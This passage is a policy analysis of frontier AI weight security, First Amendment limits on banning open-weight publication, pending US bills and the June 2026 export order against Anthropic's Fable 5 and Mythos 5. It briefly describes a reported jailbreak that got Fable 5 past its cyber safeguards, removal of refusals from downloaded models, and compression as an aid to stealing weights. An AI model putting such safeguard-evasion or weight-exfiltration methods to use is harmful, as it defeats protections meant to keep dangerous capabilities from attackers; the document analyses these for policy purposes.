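A made-up example shows how much the first reason could matter. Suppose three laboratories each have an independent 5 percent chance of leaking their weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. A single project could be nearly three times as likely to leak as any one laboratory and still leak less often than the three combined. But a leak from the project would expose the country's best model, while a leak from one of the three laboratories might expose a weaker one.

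Forethought also gives reasons for doubt. Some weak points increase with the number of projects, but others, such as staff and buildings, increase with total size. If three laboratories with 100 employees each became a crash programme with 1,000, there would be over three times as many people to bribe, blackmail or fool. Critics of the note replied that a merged project should be easier to defend than separate projects with the same total resources, for instance because it would have to check only one set of software libraries instead of three. They are right about a merger that keeps the same budget, but a government that created a project to race China would probably expand it. Even then, total headcount is a crude measure, because a project with 1,000 employees could be safer than one with 300 if only 20 of the 1,000 could access the weights.

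Another concern is that a single project would attract stronger and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready. Critics answered that stealing an early model would do limited harm, because the model would be too weak to be dangerous or to speed up the thief's research much. This is reasonable if security improves faster than the models. Forethought points out that the government could also require strict security at several companies, or pay for it, without merging them.

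Forethought argues that better security would stop weaker attackers but might not stop China, which has the skill and would have even more reason to steal from a project meant to beat it. Critics objected that harder targets should discourage China too. Both can be true, since tighter security would discourage every attacker to some extent but matter least to the one with the most money and the most to gain. If the Chinese government stole the weights, it would probably not publish them, but it could share them with Chinese companies, which could then distil them into models that they publish.

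Strong security would also be difficult for any project, however large. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, warned in a 2024 report that protecting weights well enough might require large investments starting immediately. Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn that compressing weights can make them easier to smuggle out of a data centre. In a later report, RAND judges research insights much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. A project could therefore protect its weights and still leak methods that would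 help a foreign developer train a comparable model.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks suggest that the risk of a leak may depend more on how many outsiders receive the weights than on how many projects there are. Both models leaked through outside recipients, so a single project that gave its weights to nobody would prevent that kind of leak. Forethought suggests that many companies could fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access to them. If the project gave those companies its weights for that purpose, their employees could leak them, just as the researchers who received LLaMA could.

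## Whether a US law against publishing weights would survive in court

A national project could keep its own weights secret, but it would need a law to stop other Americans from publishing theirs. Suppose Congress creates a single government project for frontier AI and forbids anyone else to publish the weights of a model above a certain capability threshold without a licence from the Commerce Department. A California start-up trains a model that scores just above the threshold and applies for a licence to post it for download. The department refuses, and the start-up sues, arguing that the refusal violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

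No court has ruled on whether model weights are speech, so lawyers on both sides would have to argue from older cases about code, film censorship, video games and social media.

The start-up would ask the judge to let it publish while the case continued, but the judge would probably refuse. The government would argue that nobody can take weights back once they are out, and the Fifth Circuit accepted the same argument about gun files in 2016. Bernstein won before the Ninth Circuit panel four years after suing over his encryption code, and a language model released four years late would be badly out of date. The law could therefore hold back this particular model even if the start-up eventually won.

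The start-up would also have to decide how much of the law to attack. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court told lower courts not to strike down a whole law unless its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The start-up would do better to challenge the refusal of its own licence, and the case would then depend heavily on evidence about its model.

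### Why weights might not be speech

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret by reading them. Experts can learn about a model by running it or by analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein argues that weights are more like machinery than language, because people rarely send them to tell one another something and instead send them so that a computer can run them.

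Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein went further in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argued that nobody speaks through a model, because an automated process sets the weights and the developer doesn't know most of what the model can produce. ChatGPT can accurately describe how the western corn rootworm mates, though OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it, and can pick Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expression when someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Salib and his colleagues think weights fail both parts of that test.

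The test is less strict than it sounds. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade, the Court said the First Amendment unquestionably covers Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", neither of which has a message that anyone could state. So weights could still be protected even though nobody can read them. But Pollock and Carroll made their works for people to look at or read. The lack of a speaker is a better argument against protecting weights than the fact that they are unreadable.

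Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and the First Amendment would then apply, though the government could still win. Users may also have a right to run a model, much as the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads its machine code. Rozenshtein thinks this second exception would seldom matter, because most people use models that a company hosts and don't need the weights. That holds as long as the start-up can host its model. If the national project also had a monopoly on hosting, people who couldn't get the weights couldn't use the model.

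### Why they might be

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argues the opposite. He distinguishes an AI system's algorithms from its weights, though people usually call both code. The algorithms are instructions, which courts have let governments regulate fairly freely. The weights are data, and in a language model they represent a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

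Paradis relies on *Moody*, where the Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive even when algorithms did much of the curating. People can't read model weights directly, but they can't read the etchings on a CD-ROM either, and the music on it is still speech.

The comparison with a CD is the weaker part of this argument. A CD player plays the song the musician recorded, while a model produces new text that no particular person wrote. Paradis admits that models transform their sources far more than ordinary file formats do, but sees no reason in existing law for that to matter. It would matter if the First Amendment protects a song because a musician made it. The more persuasive part is the argument from editorial choice, which Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, extends from training data to the developer's choice of alignment objectives and guardrails. Barthold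 adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, which would help the start-up's users even if the start-up itself had expressed nothing. But Barthold is defending model outputs, and a court could protect those without protecting the weights that generate them.

Some justices also doubt whether decisions made with AI count as editorial choices. After *Moody*, Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court? (Part One)* pointed out that almost every justice had expressed some scepticism about AI tools. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts. A developer who carefully selects training data has made more choices than that, but the model's dangerous abilities may not reflect any of them.

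The last argument for protection is that researchers use weights to share knowledge. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla led a joint comment to the Commerce Department warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", as Rozenshtein quotes it. In separate comments, CDT (2024) told the department that it might have to tailor any action on open models to the First Amendment. A researcher who studies how a model represents facts can't put the evidence into a paper, so colleagues need the weights to check the work. Rozenshtein replies that weights may resemble scientific data but that most people who download them just want to run the model. He is probably right about most downloads. The argument would still help a university laboratory that publishes a model for others to study, but it would be much less help to a start-up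 that publishes one mainly to attract customers.

### Where the start-up sues

By late 2026 scholars had not settled the question. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether weights are protected expression, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the answer unclear. The closest court cases concern other questions about AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of whether a state can make AI companies disclose information. That dispute is about forcing companies to speak, so a court could decide it without addressing weights.

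The start-up's location would therefore matter. In Ohio it could cite *Junger*, which protects source code, and argue that weights deserve the same protection. In New Jersey it would face the Third Circuit's more demanding ruling of February 2026. California has no binding appeals court decision on the question, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion.

Wherever it sued, the start-up should include in its complaint the kind of detail that Defense Distributed left out. It could name researchers who plan to study the model, describe what they hope to learn, and explain which training choices its staff made and why.

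### If the court finds no protection

The government would win most easily if the court ruled that weights are purely functional. The court would then ask only whether Congress could rationally have thought the law would serve a legitimate purpose. Laws almost always pass this test, known as rational basis review. The government would not need to test the start-up's model or prove that anyone had ever misused one like it.

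The government could also get this test applied by describing the law as ordinary industry regulation. LPE Project's *The TikTok Ban and the Limits of the First Amendment* points out that courts traditionally reviewed limits on broadcaster ownership under rational basis, even though Congress and regulators adopted them partly to shape public debate. A law reserving frontier AI for one national project is similar in some ways, but a broadcaster who can't buy a second station can still speak through the first, while the start-up could not publish its weights anywhere.

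Even if it lost its free-speech claim, the start-up could argue that the department had refused its licence arbitrarily. Federal courts can normally overturn an agency's decision on that ground. Congress could rule out such a challenge, as it did when it barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list. The government still could not lawfully stop the start-up from publishing a paper on how it trained the model.

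### If the court applies intermediate scrutiny

A court seems most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny, because that lets it avoid a firm answer about what weights are. It can assume that publishing them is partly expressive and then ask whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate what the weights do. The Second Circuit took roughly this approach to DeCSS.

The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Preventing mass casualties easily counts as an important government interest, so the two sides would argue about whether this model was dangerous and whether keeping it offline would help.

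To make a serious case, the government would start by testing the model itself. Testers could remove its refusals, as anyone who downloaded it could, and give it to people with little training in biology. If those people planned a dangerous experiment much better than a similar group using the internet and existing open models, the government would have evidence of harm from this release in particular. It could run a similar trial with attacks on computer networks. It would also need to explain why hosting the model is safer, which is fairly simple because the host keeps control of it.

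The comparison with existing models would be the difficult part. The start-up would point out that Kimi K3 is already available for download and that a terrorist who was denied an American model could use a Chinese one. Judge Richey declined to consider a similar argument about encryption in *Karn*, but a court that required the law to reduce the harm directly, as the court in *Junger* suggested, would have to consider it. The government could answer that Congress may address a problem one part at a time. The Supreme Court accepted that answer in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to about 170 million American users. The Court also gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do with those users' data.

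No app beyond Congress's reach was already exposing the same data as TikTok. Open models do have equivalents in circulation that Congress can do nothing about, so the government's case would depend on where the law set its threshold. If the threshold were above the best public model, each refusal would keep a new ability out of circulation, at least until a foreign developer caught up. If it were below, the law would mostly stop Americans from publishing what anyone could already get. A threshold that Congress wrote as a fixed score would gradually fall below the best public model as public models improved.

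Salib and colleagues, writing in Lawfare about the California bill, expected courts to uphold rules against releasing dangerous models. They thought a regulator could block a model for failing a test set in good faith, even if no developer yet knew how to pass it. They compared this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which would be valid even though it stopped protesters from burning effigies. But they thought a regulator could not lawfully, for example, reject every developer's safety certification without reading it, or deliberately set standards too high for anyone to meet.

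Those examples are a problem for a national project. If Congress made the project the country's only frontier developer, officials would have a reason to refuse every licence, even for models that passed the safety tests. Internal emails about protecting the project's lead would be good evidence for the start-up. A licensing law would be easier to defend without the monopoly, or at least with a licensing office that did not answer to the project. Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic than Salib's group and thinks the Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models (*The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*).

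### If the court applies strict scrutiny

Paradis argues that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, under which the government would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

The evidence of danger would be much the same as before, but the department would also need evidence that each alternative would fail or leave too much risk. The start-up could propose removing dangerous biology from the training data, releasing the weights first to vetted researchers, or having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers more carefully. The department could argue, for example, that a downloader can teach a model the missing biology, but it would have to demonstrate this on the start-up's model or one very like it.

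A threshold based on general capability would restrict more than necessary, because it would cover models that are excellent at law and translation but useless to a terrorist. A threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as giving accurate instructions for making a virus more contagious, would be better targeted. But it would single out models for the information they can provide, which makes the law look more like content regulation and strengthens the case for strict scrutiny. Congress should probably accept that risk, since a law narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny would also do well under the easier test.

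Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, though Paradis notes that national security cases have sometimes been an exception. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. The Court deferred to the government's view that any help would free up resources for violence. But that ban covered only people working with known terrorist organisations, and the start-up would be publishing to everybody. Paradis also thinks the government would be on safer legal ground if it banned systems from generating instructions for crimes such as making illegal drugs. But the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce such a ban after release, so the ban would do little about the danger that worried Congress.

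### If the court treats the licence as a prior restraint

The start-up would also object to needing permission before publishing. If weights are speech, this objection could defeat the law even where punishing the start-up after publication would be valid.

The strictest form of the rule is Justice Stewart's standard from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires near-certainty of immediate harm. A laboratory test can show what a model could help someone do, but not that anyone will do it, or when. Only unusually specific evidence would come close to meeting the standard, such as intelligence that a particular group had otherwise prepared an attack and was waiting for the weights to carry it out. If a court applied Stewart's standard more strictly than Judge Warren did in the hydrogen bomb case, the department would nearly always lose.

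Courts are more likely to uphold a licensing system that firmly limits the officials who run it. Vagle argues that Congress should build First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because those protections might save the law if a court later ruled that weights were speech. Without them, the court could strike down the whole law and leave nothing in its place.

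The main model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor may delay a film only briefly before a court reviews the decision, and that the court must rule promptly. It also held that the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Other cases require definite standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence just because they dislike the applicant. The export rules in *Bernstein* failed on nearly all these points.

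For the start-up's model, the law would have to list the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal and specify how testers measure them. Congress could give the department 30 days to run the tests. To block publication for longer, the department would have to persuade a judge, and the start-up's lawyers could question its evidence. This would be harder for the department if the evidence were classified. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court declined to consider classified material that the government offered but the company's lawyers had not been allowed to see.

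These protections suit films better than weights. If the department missed its deadline on a film, the film could open, but a later conviction could still stop further showings, whereas weights released after a missed deadline would be public for good. A judge would therefore feel strong pressure to grant every extension, and in a busy year the brief delay that *Freedman* allows could become a long one. Courts may also not require the full set of protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for events in a public park, the Court required only adequate standards and access to the courts, because the permits had nothing to do with what people said. The government would argue that a licence based on capability is similar.

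Anthropic confirmed in October that it was showing lawmakers a draft bill under which a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The imminence requirement resembles Stewart's test, which should make such an order relatively easy to defend, but it would also make orders rare. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The objection is strong for open weights, because the damage may come years after publication, when a court can no longer do anything about it.

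### Limits on training, hosting and use

A ban on publishing is the hardest kind of AI control to defend under the First Amendment. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by regulating a step other than publication.

If only the national project could legally carry out very large training runs, the start-up could not lawfully create a model that needed one, and the government would not have to censor it. The government would describe this as a limit on running a large industrial facility. Paradis would object, since he thinks laws about the size and design of language models also burden speech, and Barthold's argument suggests the same about any rule on which data a developer may use. A limit on computing power that applied equally to language models, weather simulations and protein research would be much safer in court than one that singled out language models. But it would not cover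 the start-up's model if the start-up had used better methods to train it below the limit, distilled it from another model, or fine-tuned one downloaded from China.

Hosting is a continuing service to customers, so the government could require hosts to check who their customers are, keep records and report attacks. Banks and telephone companies already have similar duties. A rule about which political opinions a hosted model may express would be harder to defend, and even Salib's group thinks a court should strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticise the government. Limits on use are the easiest to defend. Nobody has a First Amendment right to use a model to break into a hospital's computers, and existing criminal law covers most of the worst cases. But punishing misuse requires catching the person, and open weights make that harder because they can run on a private machine.

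These differences suggest that a national project should rely mainly on restricting training. It would then need a publication ban only for capable models that someone could make without a large training run. There are few such models for now, but they include most of what universities and start-ups produce, and those developers would also have the best claim to be publishing research.

### Acting without Congress

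The hypothetical assumes that Congress has passed a clear law. A president who tried to impose the same ban alone would probably face trouble before any court reached the First Amendment. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and whether one government project should be the only source of advanced AI is plainly such a question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

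No existing law is well suited to banning the publication of weights. The Defense Production Act might let the government cut off a start-up's supply of chips, but it doesn't obviously let officials forbid the company to post a file. The president's emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners and contain an exception for "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The government could argue that weights are not informational, which would again raise the question of whether they are speech. It would also argue that courts should defer more to the president on national security, and some judges would agree.

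The Trump administration has avoided some of these legal problems by keeping its arrangements informal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes a licensing system for models. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the system, so it was unclear even which models it covered. An informal system works while large companies want good relations with Washington, but it gives officials little power over a start-up that posts its weights without asking. If officials threatened the start-up's hosting provider, the start-up could cite *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech.

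### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would provide the missing authority. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no separate rule for open weights, so the bills' effect on open release would come from these general powers.

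Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the hypothetical, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If "release" includes posting weights, as it does in ordinary usage, the start-up could not publish its weights until it had approval. The prior restraint objection would therefore apply fully, and the law's deadlines and standards would matter a great deal. Independent organisations would carry out the testing, which might give a court more trustworthy evidence than tests by an agency with a stake in the case.

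Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Developers could presumably release a model unless the government stepped in, which is better for the start-up than needing permission. But an official who blocked a model under a law without fixed standards would have trouble showing that the decision wasn't arbitrary. An earlier version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, set requirements based on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such rules would be lighter for a young company, but they would leave a gap if a small company released a dangerous model.

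The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and later released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. That limit would be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing because it controls development.

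The draft's liability rules might affect open weights more than its power to block them. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A company that publishes its weights cannot watch for such actions or correct the model, as it could if it hosted the model itself, so it would be taking on a risk with no obvious end. Its lawyers or insurers might veto the release even if no official refused a licence, which would leave no refusal to challenge in court. A developer's decision to publish would also depend heavily on whether it would be liable after someone else had retrained its model.

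All three would come too late for many models. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Such an order could stop the start-up from posting its weights, but if the start-up had posted them the day before, the order would not bind anyone else who had already downloaded them. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

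## US export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain technology, and the department has used this power on AI models twice since January 2025. First, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the encryption controls of the late 1990s under an earlier name, wrote a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models. Then, in June 2026, the Commerce Secretary used a letter to restrict two models from one company. Neither measure covered weights that anyone could already download.

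### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department considered restrictions on open weights in 2024 but did not impose any. In July of that year, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported that there was too little evidence to justify them. The agency did not rule out restrictions, and recommended that the government keep watching for new risks.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the Federal Register text is titled, revised the existing controls on chips and added a new one on model weights. BIS gives each kind of controlled item a code, and the code for weights was ECCN 4E091. Under it, a company needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.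 An H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a training run of that size would take one chip

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 32,000 chips three months. The control extended to some weights produced outside the United States. In the regulatory text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, officials also listed a new warning sign for cloud companies: certain foreign customers who wanted help training a model that large.

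Published weights were exempt. BIS explained that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that for now the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks. A closed model was also exempt if the most advanced published model had taken more computing to train. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as a threshold that floats upwards. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence, apparently even if that developer was Chinese. This makes some sense, because a licence for a closed model achieves little once foreigners can download a model as large for free. It also meant that foreign developers could loosen an American control by publishing their models.

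*The Open-Weight Paradox* correctly objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the export control system. Without the exemption, however, the rule would have required a licence to publish, and courts had ruled against such a requirement for encryption in *Bernstein*. Removing the exemption would also have had little effect on developers in China.

The weight control never had any practical effect because companies never had to comply with it. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave them 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation, and BIS told companies it would not enforce it. The rule was not formally rescinded until 16 November 2026, 22 months after publication, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on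 Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was essentially the company's powerful Mythos model with added safeguards meant to prevent misuse such as cyberattacks. Days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

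HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

The letter cited legal powers but named no specific danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. By its account, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing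 models over jailbreaks like this one would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

Other accounts make the problem sound worse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that researchers had accessed the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon and that the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, so it is hard to say whether the danger justified the order.

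The procedure is easier to criticise. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process they understood the law to require, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether officials had given the company a chance to fix the problem voluntarily. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

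### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

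According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic added a single filter to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic also agreed to a set of security commitments. These measures fit Anthropic's description of the problem as narrow, though they also suggest that there was something to fix.

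OpenAI went through a milder version of this without an export order. On 26 June, it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their names with officials. OpenAI objected to such arrangements as a long-term default but accepted this one as the quickest way to a wider release. CAISI tested the models, and the administration cleared them on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the official concern was again cybersecurity.

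OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it may have felt more pressure to comply than the wording of the request suggests. A company that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason to accept a short delay.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The June order depended on treating access to a model as an export of it. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it or otherwise receive its code. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have relied on and were still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over this kind of access. Mayer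 Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither, because the user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but they were a tiny share of the people it affected.

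The government's best reply is probably distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train a good imitation on a model's answers, then access does let some of the technology out. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it towards the source code. The comparison helps Anthropic, though distillation may be a good deal more practical than reverse engineering. The distillation argument fits an organisation that sends a model enormous numbers of questions, but it doesn't explain why a single accountant in Toronto needs a licence.

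Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of what the user receives, since the user receives the answer. But it would support a rule about particular outputs, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models and did not say which controlled items they might help develop.

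The letter also invoked a rule about military intelligence agencies in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but finds no precedent for using the rule to restrict every foreign person in the world. The export lawyer Loveless (2026) presents the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials feared that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the details later. This is a decent defence of acting fast, but it does less to show that Congress had given the department the power to stop access.

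Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that models are exempt as "informational materials". Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which probably gave the company most of what it wanted from the court.

BIS has since moved towards controlling remote access by regulation, though this applies to computing power. Its rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The rule narrows the old position on hosted services but doesn't abandon it, and it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's reply is an export.

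### The reaction abroad

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with almost no conditions. Z.ai promoted it as a model any business could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe all three announcements as responses to the order, not coincidences.

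That is believable for the advertising, where Sakana's slogan leaves little doubt, but much less so for the models themselves. Z.ai could not have trained a large model overnight, and a city government is unlikely to have built one in two days. Z.ai might have brought its release forward, or kept to its planned date and changed the sales pitch. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence about when any of the three had planned to release.

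The evidence on whether customers moved is even weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with about 61 percent of usage among the top models. They use the figure to argue that American chip controls backfired. But the figure covers well over a year, and the order was less than three weeks old when they published, so the figure cannot measure the order's effect. OpenRouter also serves developers who can switch models easily, and they may not resemble customers such as banks with long contracts. The other examples, Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates, were both built on Qwen and date from 2025.

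A proper test would compare weekly usage before and after 12 June, preferably among businesses that had been using Fable 5. The result would still be hard to interpret, because GLM-5.2 arrived one day into the suspension and some people would have tried it just because it was new and free. Others could have stayed with Anthropic and gone back to an older Claude model.

The claim that the order caused a shift to open models remains unproven. A slower effect is plausible, because businesses and governments abroad learned that the US government could cut off an American model overnight. Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post encouraging customers to use open-weight models to keep control, though it may have had a commercial motive, since it sells software for running them.

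Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate one domestic effect of a ban on foreign nationals. They write that it would bar most engineers at the leading laboratories from using their own models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. But the legal definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born. The share of staff barred must therefore be lower, though still large enough to disrupt a laboratory, or a national project that hired only citizens and permanent residents.

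### Why the order did not reach open models

The government had two leading closed models switched off within hours, without owning a share in Anthropic or going to court. It could do this because the company held the weights on servers it controlled and had a great deal to lose by disobeying. This weakens one argument for a national project, that it would let officials stop a hosted model quickly. Officials have shown that they can already do this to a private company, at least until a court rules otherwise.

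The order did not affect GLM-5.2, which people could still download while Fable 5 was offline. The House members had asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. If those models did, the order mostly inconvenienced Anthropic's customers; otherwise, it gained some time against one particular technique.

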